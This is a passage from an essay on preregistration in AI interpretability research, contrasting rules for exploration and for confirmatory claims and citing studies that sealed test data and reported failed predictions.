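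Researchers are likely to object most strongly that preregistration, or writing plans in advance, will stifle exploration. Buja and colleagues warn that rigid testing can lead to "missed discovery", in which an analyst never notices a structure because no planned test would detect it. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for preregistration in AI research, cites evidence that it can cause stress and make projects longer, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. These drawbacks are a good reason not to preregister every look at a feature, but a much weaker reason not to preregister the final test of a claim.

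### Rules for exploring and rules for claiming

Most of the conflict disappears if the two activities have different rules.

| | Exploring | Claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of features | By taste or any score | Fixed before the test |
| Data | Anything except the sealed part | The sealed part, opened once |
| Changes to the label or test | Free, with a count of attempts | None, or disclosed as departures from the plan |
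| Outcome | A hypothesis | A result, whether or not it favours the claim |

Several recent studies of neural networks work this way. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) marks every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. For two of its studies, the software blocked access to the test data until the researchers had committed a plan. They also recorded predictions with probabilities before each exploratory stage, which is the information that a subjective measure of interest needs.

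The number of attempts matters because experiments on models are easy to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a form on which researchers state how many prompt versions they tried and which models they used during development. The same form could include the number of features a team looked at.

Studies that fixed their plans in advance have still produced surprises. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of active features in Gemma and found the opposite. This result is more credible because the researchers fixed the analysis before seeing the outcome. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers had also named seven groups of results that would refute their ideas, and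 two of these occurred.

The rules can, however, delay confirming a hypothesis. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a planned test on 293 pairs of examples failed. Later exploration suggested a more precise hypothesis, but the researchers had already used their test data, so they reported the hypothesis as unconfirmed. Confirming it would take a new study with fresh data, which they had not started.
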